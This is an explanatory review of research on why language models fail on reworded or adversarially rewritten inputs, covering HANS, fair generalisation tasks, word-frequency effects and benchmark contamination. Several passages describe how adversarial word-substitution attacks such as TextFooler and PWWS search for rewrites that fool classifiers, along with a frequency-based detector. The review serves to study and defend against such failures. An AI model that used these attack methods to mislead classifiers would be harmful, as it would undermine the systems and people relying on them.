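If A is 0.9, the model fails on 10% of single wordings. The same model has a 41% chance of failing at least once across five wordings, and a 99.5% chance across fifty. As the number of attempts grows, the share of problems with at least one failure approaches the share for which any failing wording exists. The remaining share is worst-case accuracy, the share of problems that the model answers correctly under every phrasing tried.

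Some methods fall in between. Iyyer and colleagues produced their paraphrases without consulting the classifier, but counted a sentence as broken if any of up to ten paraphrases failed. If failures were independent, a failure rate of about 5% per paraphrase would break about 40% of sentences with ten paraphrases each. Failures aren't independent, because paraphrases of one sentence resemble each other, but the rate per sentence can still be much higher than the rate per paraphrase.

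TextFooler's guided search lowers accuracy mostly by targeting the words on which the model's decision depends. Jin and colleagues tested a version that chose which words to replace at random, but changed the same proportion of words and selected substitutes in the same way. BERT's accuracy on short film reviews was 68.3% with this version and 11.5% with the full attack. On SNLI, the figures were 59.2% and 4.0%.

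The failures that a search finds are often specific to the model it searched. Jin and colleagues gave BERT the IMDb reviews that had fooled an older kind of neural network, and it classified 87.9% of them correctly. More of the failures carried over on SNLI, where BERT was right on only 59% to 68% of the pairs that had fooled two other models. A 99% success rate against one classifier therefore shows that a failing rewrite exists near almost every input, but not that ordinary users will often stumble on one or that another model would fail in the same place.

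Sampling comes closer to what users experience, but it requires measuring how often answers to the same wording differ. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* separates this randomness from the effect of wording by asking four models each question in seven wordings, five times per wording. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, two answers from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. Different wordings produced more disagreement than repetition in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was a model that answered only about 1% of the questions correctly.

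A sampled rate describes only the paraphrases that one particular generator tends to write, and the casual questions GPT-4.1-mini writes may not match how people actually type. Faghih and colleagues call a problem reliable for a model if the model solves it under every wording they tried, typically seven to ten, but a search through several hundred might still find a wording that makes the model fail.

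## The case that the failures show a weakness in the model

Researchers who blame the model usually argue that a sentence and its paraphrase mean the same thing, so anyone who understands both will answer them alike. On this view, a model that gets only one right must have reached that answer by some means other than understanding, perhaps by reacting to particular words.

Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, base this argument on the philosopher Gottlob Frege's distinction between what an expression refers to and its sense, the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" have different senses, but both refer to Venus. People who know this will give the same facts about Venus under either name, though people who don't may believe different things about the two. To rule out the possibility that the model didn't recognise two wordings as equivalent,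 Ohmer and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write the paraphrases itself. They also asked it each question twice in the same wording to measure how much its answers varied by chance.

When GPT-3.5 answered two questions about Olympic downhill medallists, its answers agreed 88.9% of the time if the wording was the same and 61.5% if one question was a paraphrase of the other. In most of the disagreements it named a different athlete, usually one who had won another medal. However, GPT-3.5 answered fewer than 38% of these questions correctly in any version. Many of the inconsistent answers were probably guesses, and a person who doesn't know who won a medal may also guess differently when the question is reworded.

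The full argument has five steps:

1. Anyone who understands a sentence gives the same answer to it and to its paraphrase.
2. The model answered a sentence correctly and a true paraphrase of it incorrectly.
3. So its correct answer rested on something other than understanding.
4. The training data were sufficient to learn the task.
5. So the failure shows a weakness in the model.

Those who blame a faulty test deny step 2, while those who blame a data gap can accept the first three steps but deny step 4. Critics of step 1 point out that people are also inconsistent and that someone can have an ability without always using it.

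*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) gives a reason to expect failures like the one in step 2. Developers train language models on language rather than ideas, so a model may produce different results when the same idea is put in different words.

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) describe a more cautious version of the argument, which they call the robustness strategy. They imagine a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other instructors' tests. The tutor can't be certain that the student doesn't understand arithmetic, but cheating or memorised answers are now better explanations of the good marks. In this version, step 3 is a matter of probability, and its strength depends on how well the alternatives explain the same failures.

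### HANS and the three heuristics

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested what NLI models might be using instead of understanding. They kept the words of a sentence and changed its meaning. "The lawyer saw the actor" and "The actor saw the lawyer" contain the same words, but neither follows from the other. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, report that BERT, fine-tuned on the roughly 390,000 NLI sentence pairs in MNLI, wrongly classified the second as following from the first.

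McCoy and colleagues suspected that models had learned three shortcuts:

- **Lexical overlap:** a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. This wrongly takes "The doctor was paid by the actor" to entail "The doctor paid the actor."
- **Subsequence:** a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. This wrongly takes "The doctor near the actor danced" to entail "The actor danced."
- **Constituent:** a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it. This wrongly takes "If the artist slept, the actor ran" to entail "The artist slept."

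These shortcuts usually work on MNLI. Its training set has 2,158 pairs that support the lexical overlap heuristic and only 261 that contradict it. The counts are 1,274 and 72 for the subsequence heuristic, and 1,004 and 58 for the constituent heuristic. A model may not have learned much even from the exceptions. In 133 of the 261 pairs that contradict the lexical overlap heuristic, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as with "I don't care" and "I care". A model could get those right by learning a separate rule that this pattern means "contradiction".

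The researchers then built HANS, a challenge set (a test set designed to expose a suspected failure). For each heuristic, they wrote five templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. Each template produced 1,000 sentence pairs, or 30,000 in total. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, so that a model couldn't reject a hypothesis just for being absurd, like "The book read the student." They also used only verbs that appear in MNLI at least 50 times in each construction the test required. The models only had to decide whether the hypothesis followed.

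BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. On HANS, where guessing would score 50%, its accuracy was:

| Heuristic | Where the heuristic is right | Where the heuristic is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

The model scored 0% on sentence pairs in which the subject and object, such as the lawyer and the actor, swap places. It did better on some other constructions. For example, it correctly classified 39% of pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor" as non-entailment. Three older types of model scored at most 11% in any category where the heuristic was wrong.

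People found HANS fairly hard, but their mistakes followed a different pattern from BERT's. Crowdworkers got 76% of a sample right and were about as accurate when the hypothesis followed (75%) as when it didn't (77%). Three linguists averaged 97%. BERT scored near-perfectly when the hypothesis followed and very low when it didn't, as expected of a model using the shortcuts, so HANS is good evidence for step 3.

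HANS is much weaker evidence for step 4. SPINN, which receives each sentence's grammatical structure as part of its input, did better on two of the heuristics than two other models trained only on MNLI. This suggests that MNLI contains some evidence against the shortcuts. But BERT can tell subjects from objects in other tests, and McCoy and colleagues concluded that it scored 0% on swapped sentences largely because MNLI doesn't show how that distinction matters for inference. Adding training examples like those in HANS also removed most of the failures.

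### A test with provably sufficient data

Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) tried to settle step 4 by proof in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*. They call training data fair if a simple baseline learner can master the task from that data.

The definition applies to tasks that can be solved in stages, like a sum with brackets. A tree shows the order of the stages, and at each branching point a function combines the values from below into a new value. The baseline learner receives the shape of the tree and, for each training example, the correct value at every point. It stores what each function returns for each combination of inputs, then answers new examples by looking up these results from the bottom of the tree to the top. The data are guaranteed to be fair if they include every combination of inputs that each function can receive.

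Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with eight sentences of propositional logic. T and F stand for true and false, ¬ reverses a value, and ε leaves it unchanged. A sentence with ⇒ ("if … then") is false only when the left side is true and the right side is false.

| Training sentence | Right side | Whole sentence | Test sentence | Right side | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T ⇒ εF | F | F | T ⇒ ¬T | F | F |
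| T ⇒ ¬F | T | T | T ⇒ εT | T | T |
| F ⇒ ¬T | F | T | F ⇒ ¬F | T | T |
| F ⇒ εT | T | T | F ⇒ εF | F | T |

The four training sentences show ¬ and ε acting on both T and F, and ⇒ with all four combinations of true and false. The learner can therefore work out T ⇒ ¬T, which it has not seen, because it has memorised that ¬ turns T into F and that ⇒ returns F when the left side is T and the right side is F. If F ⇒ ¬T were missing from the training data, the remaining sentences would not show what ¬ does to T, and a wrong answer to T ⇒ ¬T would not be evidence of a weakness.

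A shortcut can still fit fair data. The rule "a sentence is false if it begins with T and contains no ¬, and otherwise true" is right about all four training sentences but wrong about T ⇒ ¬T and T ⇒ εT. The baseline learner avoids this shortcut only because its design makes it work through the tree. Failure on fair data therefore shows that a model doesn't tend to combine the parts in the right way, even though the data contain everything needed to do so.

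Geiger and colleagues then built a much harder inference task of the same kind. For example, the premise "Every tall kid happily kicks every rock" entails "No tall kid does not kick some large rock". The difficulty comes from negation and the quantifiers "every", "some", "no" and "not every". The researchers replaced the English words with artificial tokens and treated any two different nouns or verbs as unrelated, so the models had almost no word meanings to learn. They trained the models on 500,000 of the more than 10²⁶ possible sentence pairs and tested them on 10,000 others. They also confirmed that the baseline learner could solve the task perfectly from the training data. To give the neural models comparable help, the researchers also trained them on the correct relations between matching phrases within each pair.

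| Model | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | 88.0% | 54.0% |
| Word-by-word network (LSTM) | 98.4% | 52.5% |
| LSTM with attention | 73.7% | 47.3% |
| Tree network, each sentence separately | 67.0% | 53.7% |
| Task-specific tree network, both sentences together | 99.7% | 80.2% |
| The same, with a richer way of combining phrases | 99.9% | 90.3% |

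Guessing would score about 33% on this task. Geiger and colleagues blame the standard models' architecture. Three of them compress the premise and the hypothesis into separate vectors before comparing them, but the task requires comparing the two phrase by phrase. The LSTM with attention can match individual words across the sentences, but it can't go on to match larger and larger phrases. Doubling the size of the vectors made almost no difference. Extra training examples soon brought the task-specific models to a perfect score, but the standard models did well only with so many examples that memorising was enough. The standard models had sufficient data and still could not do the task, so this is a clear case of model weakness.

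The artificial task is easier than natural language in most respects, because it has no ambiguity, no idioms and almost no vocabulary to learn. A model that can't handle "every" and "not" under these conditions is unlikely to learn them better from ordinary text alone, so the failures are still relevant to natural language.

But these models started from random word vectors, so they lacked the help a pretrained model gets from training on a vast number of sentences containing "every" and "not". The proof would also be hard to repeat for questions about Wikipedia, because someone would have to write down every step from each paragraph and question to the answer. The experiment therefore shows that some architectures have real weaknesses, but it can't show whether a particular failure on SQuAD or MNLI is due to one.

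It also predates today's models, and none of the six was a transformer, the architecture behind BERT and its successors. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) asked newer language models to write proofs in an abstract logical notation that a program can check. On one task in simple propositional logic, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 succeeded on 35% of problems and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 94%. The task differs from the earlier one, but the result makes it hard to argue that general-purpose models can't learn to combine logical parts. Still, no model solved the hardest tasks in the set.

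### Abilities that a model has but does not use

A model that reaches a correct answer through a shortcut may still have the ability that the shortcut replaced. Min and colleagues distinguish two explanations of BERT's failures on HANS. Either BERT never learned the relevant grammar (the "representational inadequacy" hypothesis), or it did, but fine-tuning on MNLI didn't teach it to use that knowledge for inference (the "missed connection" hypothesis). They found support for both, because a few hundred extra examples of one construction improved BERT's answers on several others but hardly helped with passive sentences.

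If BERT had the ability it needed but had not learned to use it on this task (a "missed connection"), step 3 still holds, since its correct answers on MNLI may still have come from counting shared words. But this undermines step 5, because if a few examples are enough to make a model use an ability, the failure came from a gap in the training data.

Philosophers and linguists similarly distinguish competence, what a system can do, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. Grzankowski and colleagues cite counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", which many language models get wrong. A model may receive the word as chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters. They compare the mistake to a problem with eyesight rather than with reasoning.

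Something similar may explain part of the inconsistency between paraphrases. Faghih and colleagues found that models often answered a question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another, even when the researchers turned off random word choice. The model then probably has the relevant knowledge but retrieves it unreliably. This could still be a weakness, but a narrower one than a lack of understanding.

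### Whether people are consistent

Step 1 assumes that people who understand a sentence respond to its paraphrases in the same way. In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (2023), Dentella, Günther and colleagues compared seven language models with 400 people on short comprehension questions. The models performed at chance and often changed their answers when asked again, while people did better. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models don't understand language as people do, possibly because they lack a mechanism for combining grammar and meaning.

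*A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) disputes this. When people could not reread the statement after seeing the question, their accuracy fell significantly, and the model Falcon-180B-Chat outperformed them. Both people and models had particular trouble with actions that may be mutual, such as kissing.

People also have trouble with some of the constructions in HANS. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which some people who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" then said that Jerry had played the violin. This is a garden-path sentence, meaning one that leads the reader towards a wrong interpretation. Such sentences are still hard for recent models. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 46.8% on garden-path sentences and 93.7% on other difficult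 structures.

Wording affects people's answers in classification tasks too. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, gave people and models the same tasks with varied instructions. Both became less consistent when the researchers changed the set of labels or their format, but typing errors and a reversed order of labels affected people less than models. Some of the models' inconsistency may also reflect unclear texts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that rewording a prompt generally changes a model's label more often on texts that human coders also disagree about, although this varies between models.

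Step 1 is therefore too strong. A more defensible version is that people who understand an unambiguous question and have time to read it rarely change their answer because of its wording. The linguists' score of 97% on HANS is consistent with this version.

### The argument applied to large language models

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) give the most developed recent defence of the argument in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They argue that a short exam can show that a person understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few good questions will reveal the mistake.

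"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines a keystone as a minimal set of questions about a concept, chosen so that any misunderstanding people actually have would lead to at least one wrong answer. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers every question in the keystone correctly but still has the concept wrong. The name refers to Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements.

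Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, using the definition of each concept as the initial test of understanding. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When classifying examples of a concept they had defined correctly, they were wrong about 27% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They failed about 40% of the time when asked to produce or edit an example. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme. The researchers argue that no person would give this combination of answers, but they support this mainly with examples of failures, not with scores from people who took the same test.

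They also asked models to produce an example of a concept and then asked, in a separate query, whether the example was correct. On a scale where 0 means perfect agreement between the two answers and 1 means no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04. But DeepSeek-R1 made about as many mistakes as the other models when it had to apply concepts, and a test of consistency alone would miss those mistakes.

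Arkoudas and Batzoglou found contradictions of the same kind in newer models' proofs. The models often wrote proof steps that they rejected as invalid when shown the same steps in isolation. A program can check each step of these proofs, so neither a misleading paraphrase nor a careless grader can explain the contradictions. The contradictions also suggest that the models can recognise valid reasoning but don't always apply it when writing a long proof.

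Some authors draw stronger conclusions than their evidence supports. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) compared the probabilities that models assigned to their answers when questions about the same sentence were worded differently. For most models the correlation was below 0.2, and the paper takes this as confirmation that they lack robust causal understanding. But one model, with 7 billion parameters, had a correlation above 0.7, so by the same reasoning it might understand causes.

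That reverse inference, from consistency to understanding, is also common. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) says that being able to express one meaning in various forms indicates that a model has some representation of that meaning. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, give reason for caution about this inference. They measured how often ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, agreed with their own earlier outputs across 491 concepts. They then tested the models on medical cases in which doctors had confirmed that language models make mistakes. The more self-consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for benchmark scores.

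This finding makes consistency a poor measure of understanding, because a model can reach the same wrong answer every time. It doesn't contradict step 1, which is only the claim that understanding produces consistency. The finding is a correlation across ten models in one field, so it may not hold elsewhere.

None of these experiments establishes step 4 for large language models. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) attributes the failures to architecture because models fail even when a problem states its premises and rules explicitly. In one of its examples, a model is told that all birds are animals and that an albatross is a bird, but fails to infer that an albatross is an animal. Stating the premises explicitly rules out poor presentation as the cause, but not insufficient training. In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) say that several things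 together make models sensitive to how a problem is framed: human biases in the training text, the design of the transformer, and later training on human raters' judgments. To separate these causes the way Geiger and colleagues did, researchers would need to know what was in the training data, which most developers do not publish.

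## The case that the failures show a gap in the training data

Researchers who blame the training data accept that the model failed but deny that the failure shows an inability. They argue that a model can learn only the distinctions its training data contain, so a wrong answer is evidence of a weakness in the model only if the data supported the right answer. For example, the lexical overlap shortcut agreed with most of the relevant training pairs in MNLI, so the data supported learning it.

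The argument holds only if adversarial rewrites differ systematically from the training data and that difference causes the failures.

### Three kinds of test under one heading

Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, bring together three lines of research. One studies adversarial examples. Another studies changes of domain, such as testing a classifier on tweets after training it on film reviews. The third studies dataset bias, meaning accidental patterns in a dataset that a model can exploit, and HANS belongs here. In all three, the texts change but the rule linking a text to its correct answer is supposed to stay the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. If P₀ is the training distribution, P̃ the test distribution, X the text and Y the correct answer, then

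P₀(X) ≠ P̃(X)  and  P₀(Y | X) = P̃(Y | X).

The survey also classifies the features that change. A feature s of a text is relevant to the task if its frequency depends on the correct answer y, so that P(s | y) ≠ P(s). The word "dreadful" is relevant to sentiment because it is more common in negative reviews than in reviews generally. Background features, such as formality, are equally common whatever the answer. A biased feature is irrelevant in the language as a whole but looks relevant in the training data. For example, the people who wrote NLI datasets often produced contradictions by negating the premise, so "no" and "never" predict contradiction in those datasets, and a model cannot learn from them that the pattern is accidental.

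Li and colleagues find that a remedy for failures on one kind of test only sometimes helps with the other two, though it should if all three expose the same problem. Pretraining and data augmentation that teach general knowledge of language can help both with new domains and against attacks. But removing biased examples from the training data can improve results on tests of that bias while making a model worse on new domains and easier to attack, possibly because those examples also contained useful information.

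The unified account describes the tests better than it explains the failures. People handle most changes of domain and style without trouble, so calling a rewrite "shifted" doesn't explain why a model can't. The account also assumes that a rewrite keeps the same correct answer, which may not hold, because Li and colleagues warn that some attacks change the answer people would give. The explanation also risks being circular when an attack searches for failures. Such an attack keeps only wordings that the model gets wrong, so its output differs from ordinary text partly because the model fails on it. To avoid this circularity, researchers need a property of the rewrites that they can measure without looking at the model's answers. Frequency is the property they have studied most.

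### Rare words and rare phrases

Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, compared the words that attacks remove with the words they put in. They attacked RoBERTa on 2,000 IMDb reviews with PWWS, Genetic and two simpler baselines. The random baseline replaces random words with random synonyms from WordNet. The prioritised baseline builds on it by choosing the synonym that most lowers the model's confidence in the correct label. The researchers report average logarithms of how often the words occur in the training reviews, which correspond roughly to these counts:

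| Method | Typical count of removed words | Typical count of substitutes | RoBERTa's accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2,000 | 30 | 87.3% |
| Prioritised | 2,000 | 37 | 41.5% |
| Genetic | 670 | 40 | 47.7% |
| PWWS | 990 | 81 | 41.0% |

Every method replaced common words with much rarer ones, so the rewrites do differ systematically from the training data. But the table shows that rarity can't be the whole cause of the failures. RoBERTa's accuracy on unaltered reviews was 93.4%. The random baseline lowered it by only about 6 points, while the prioritised baseline, which introduced words that were about as rare, lowered it by more than 50. Much of the drop in frequency may occur because common words tend to have rarer synonyms.

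The pattern is still regular enough to help detect attacks. Mozes and colleagues built a detector that replaces each rare word in a text with a more common near-synonym, then flags the text if the model's confidence falls sharply. In one short review, PWWS changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous", and RoBERTa's label changed from positive to negative. The detector restored both original words, and the label changed back. On IMDb, it caught 76% of PWWS's successful attacks and wrongly flagged 9% of unaltered reviews. However, some of these rare words are also wrong for the context, since few readers would accept "odoriferous" as a paraphrase of "sweet" in a film review.

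The researchers also tried limiting the attacks to substitutes as common as the words they replaced. The attacks became much weaker, but this doesn't prove that rarity had made them effective, because the limit also left fewer substitutes to choose from.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, extended the analysis to n-grams, which are sequences of n neighbouring words. They define the n-gram frequency of a text as the average number of times its n-grams occur in the training set. For a text x of L words,

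Φₙ(x) = [φ(g₁) + φ(g₂) + … + φ(g_{L−n+1})] / (L − n + 1),

where gᵢ is the n-gram starting at word i and φ(gᵢ) is its count in the training set.

One example shows why word sequences matter. A reviewer doubts that "even very small children will be impressed by this tired retread", and an attack replaces "impressed" with "stunning". The full sentence has 16 words and so 15 pairs of neighbouring words.

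| | Count before | Count after | Change in the sentence's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word itself | 6 | 22 | (22 − 6) / 16 = +1 |
| The two pairs containing it, added together | 5 | 0 | (0 − 5) / 15 = −0.33 |

The new word is more common than the old one, but the phrases it forms, "be stunning" and "stunning by", never occur in the training set. They are also bad English, so a low n-gram frequency may indicate a grammatical error as well as an unfamiliar phrase.

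Lu and colleagues ran six attacks, including TextFooler and PWWS, against three kinds of classifier on film reviews and news articles. Single words became less frequent in 91% of the successful rewrites, word pairs in 94% and three-word sequences in 87%. To test the effect of frequency without an attack selecting for failures, the researchers also made random substitutions in IMDb reviews, some that lowered n-gram frequency and some that raised it. A classifier became less confident in the correct label when the wording became rarer, but its confidence stayed about the same when the wording became more common. This supports the idea that lower frequency helps cause the failures, though its effect is probably much smaller than the attacks' success rates suggest.

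Lu and colleagues then trained classifiers on rare wording, favouring the substitutions that most reduced the frequency of word pairs. Ordinary adversarial training instead uses the model's own gradients to find substitutions that increase its error. On IMDb, training on rare wording raised average accuracy under three attacks from 10.7% to 69.3%, compared with 68.2% for the gradient method. BERT's accuracy on the original reviews fell only from 94.1% to 93.3%.

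After training, the classifiers did much better under attack and only slightly worse on the original texts, as we would expect if the failures came from a gap in the training data. But the training mixed the synonyms available for each word, so the classifiers may mainly have learned to treat those synonyms alike. Rewrites of a different kind, such as changes to sentence structure, would better test whether they had learned to cope with unfamiliar language.

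### Familiar and unfamiliar wording in large language models

Researchers can count the words in a set of film reviews, but they can rarely count the words in a large language model's training data, because most developers don't publish it. The training data is also so large that few ordinary words will be missing. In a corpus of a trillion words, a word that makes up one millionth of the text still occurs a million times. The proposed gap is therefore between familiar and less familiar wording, and researchers use frequency in public text as a proxy for frequency in training.

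*Adam's Law* (Lu, Z.L. and colleagues, 2026) describes the most direct test. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini for ten paraphrases of each GSM8K question in common words and ten in rarer ones, and kept the most and least frequent of the twenty. They measured a sentence's frequency as the geometric mean of its words' frequencies in public text. Three annotators then compared both versions with the original, and the researchers kept only the 738 of 1,319 questions for which all three were sure that the meaning was the same.

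| Model | Mathematics, rare wording | Mathematics, common wording | Commonsense, rare wording | Commonsense, common wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.6% | 71.5% | 70.4% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.7% | 68.7% | 67.5% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.5% | 88.8% | 75.3% | 77.0% |

Faulty paraphrases are unlikely to explain the drop of about eight points in mathematics, given how strictly they were checked. The rarer versions were also harder to read, which could explain part of the drop. They scored at a school grade of 6.4 on a standard formula based on word and sentence length, compared with 4.4 for the common versions. In a separate translation experiment, common wording still gave better results when the researchers compared only sentences of similar grammatical complexity, so complexity doesn't explain the whole effect there.

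Word frequency can also mislead a model about whether one sentence follows from another. In *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025) noticed that when a hypothesis follows from its premise, its verb tends to be more common than the premise's. For example, whispering to a friend implies talking to them, and general words like "talk" tend to be more common than specific ones like "whisper". But the pattern has exceptions, so the researchers divided a natural language inference (NLI) test set into pairs where frequency points to the right answer and pairs where it points to the wrong one. They scored models by the area under a curve (AUC), which summarises how well a model separates the two answers across confidence thresholds.

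| Model | Frequency points to the right answer | Frequency points to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 74.0 | 61.7 |
| The same, fine-tuned on inference data | 85.2 | 62.5 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 84.3 | 70.6 |
| The same, fine-tuned on inference data | 85.3 | 69.7 |

Fine-tuning widened the gap in all four models tested. LLaMA-3-8B improved by 11 points where the frequency pattern held and by less than 1 where it didn't. The fine-tuning data contained the same pattern, and the model appears to have learned it. This fits the data-gap explanation well and also shows that more data won't close a gap if the new data have the same bias as the old.

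### Memory of the test questions

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or near copies of them, in a model's training data. A model that has memorised a question and its answer can recall the answer when it sees the original wording. A reworded question may not trigger that memory, so the model has to work out the answer instead. Contamination should therefore lower scores on reworded questions even if the model's ability hasn't changed.

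Training on test examples can raise scores substantially. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on ordinary examples mixed with three copies of each of six test sets. It averaged 53.3% on those tests, compared with 42.5% for the same model fine-tuned on a similar number of ordinary examples alone.

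Navarro Carranza found that accuracy dropped by an amount that memorization could explain. Two small models each answered science questions that the other had paraphrased, with the answer options unchanged. The questions came from ARC, a multiple-choice test set, with about 300 from each of its two parts.

| Model answering | ARC-Easy, original | ARC-Easy, paraphrased | ARC-Challenge, original | ARC-Challenge, paraphrased |
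|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

A drop of 0.06 amounts to about 18 questions, net of those where the paraphrase turned a wrong answer into a right one. Navarro Carranza suggests memorisation as a possible cause, but didn't check either model for contamination and found that some paraphrases had added or lost information. A separate audit, *BenchMarker* (2026), gives the suggestion some support. It reports that 38% of ARC questions showed signs of contamination, and that models did better on those questions than on the rest. Drops were smaller in *Say It Another Way* (2025) for the best model tested, Gemma3-12B. Paraphrasing lowered its score by about 1 point on questions about social stereotypes and by at most 2.3 points on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions.

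A drop under rewording could equally come from a general fragility that has nothing to do with memory. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, separate the two by comparing a model with its peers. Suppose that models scoring 80% on the reworded questions usually score 84% on the originals. A model with those two scores is as fragile as the others. If another model scores 80% on the reworded questions and 95% on the originals, fragility accounts for 4 of its 15 points and the other 11 need a different explanation. In symbols, the unexplained part is

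δ = S(M) − H(S_ref(M)),

where S(M) is the model's score on the original test, S_ref(M) is its score on the comparison test, and H converts a comparison score into the original score that the reference models lead one to expect.

Comparing a model's scores on different versions of a test shows what it memorised. If the extra points disappear when the questions are reworded, the model had memorised particular wordings. If they remain after rewording but disappear on new questions of the same kind, it had memorised the problems themselves. Dekoninck and colleagues checked the method on models they had deliberately trained on test questions, and it detected 89% of the cases that should show up under rewording and 98% of those that should show up on new questions.

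They then applied it to 20 well-known models and four popular tests, including ARC-Challenge and GSM8K. No model lost significantly more under rewording than expected from the other models' results. On new questions, however, they found five significant effects of 3 to 8 points. These models had apparently gained an advantage from the test questions that remained when the questions were paraphrased. This is evidence against contamination as the cause of ordinary paraphrase drops, at least in models from 2024 and earlier. But the method can't detect contamination that all the models share, because it measures each model against the rest.

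Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, found a similar pattern in arithmetic. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers but the same solution steps. For 21 of the 25 models tested, the score on the original problems was above the middle of the range of scores on the new versions, often by more than one standard deviation. When only the names changed, the original score was close to the middle of the range. Changing the numbers lowered scores more. The average drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama3-8b.

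If the models had memorised the original problems, that would explain the drop, and Mirzadeh and colleagues mention contamination as a possible cause. But all 25 models were tested on the same 100 originals, so if those were slightly easier than the generated versions, most models would show the same drop. The researchers favour a deeper explanation, that the models match problems to solutions seen in training instead of reasoning formally. In one of their examples, a boy picks kiwis over three days, and five of the last day's kiwis are smaller than average. Two models subtracted the five, possibly because similar remarks in their training data required subtraction. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem, without the irrelevant remark, generally didn't help.

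Memory can also cause the opposite mistake, in which a model gives the old answer to a new question. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) took 25 well-known puzzles and wrote 149 variants with different correct answers. In one familiar riddle, a dog crosses a river without a bridge and stays dry, usually because the river is frozen. In one variant, the day is hot and rainy, the dog crosses without wetting its fur, and the model has to choose between a frozen river and a bald dog as the explanation. The leading models of the time were nearly perfect on the original puzzles. On the variants, OpenAI's o3 scored 59.7%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. Many of the wrong answers were solutions to the original puzzles.

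These variants are not adversarial examples as defined here, because the correct answer changes. They test for overstability, while paraphrases test for oversensitivity. A model that recognises a famous puzzle under any wording will do well on every paraphrase of it and still fail the variant, so a good score on paraphrases doesn't rule out memorisation.

Outsiders can rarely resolve this question by examining the training data. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) divides contamination into five types and reports that none of the documents examined addressed all five. The two people who classified the documents often disagreed, mostly about whether a type applied at all, so the exact extent of the omissions is uncertain.

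### Whether reliance on familiar wording is itself a weakness

Critics of the data-gap explanation can accept all the frequency evidence and still object that people regularly understand phrasings they have never seen. Someone who has never read "It's challenging to imagine" understands it because they know the words and how English fits together. If a model can reliably interpret a phrase only when it is common in the training data, that may itself be a weakness of the model.

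Lu and colleagues say that humans handle rare wording easily, but they didn't test any people. *Adam's Law* cites research in which word frequency affected people's brain activity while reading. People may find rare wording harder too, though a reader slowed down by an unusual word can still reach the right answer. A fair comparison would give people and models the same texts in common and rare wording and count the errors each group makes.

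The attack data also suggest that new phrasing alone isn't enough to make a model fail. In about a quarter of the rewrites that Lu and colleagues studied, the average frequency of four-word sequences didn't change, nearly always because neither the old sequences nor the new ones occurred in the training set. The classifiers had labelled those originals correctly despite their unfamiliar sequences, so they could generalise to some new phrases but not others, and frequency doesn't fully predict which ones they fail on.

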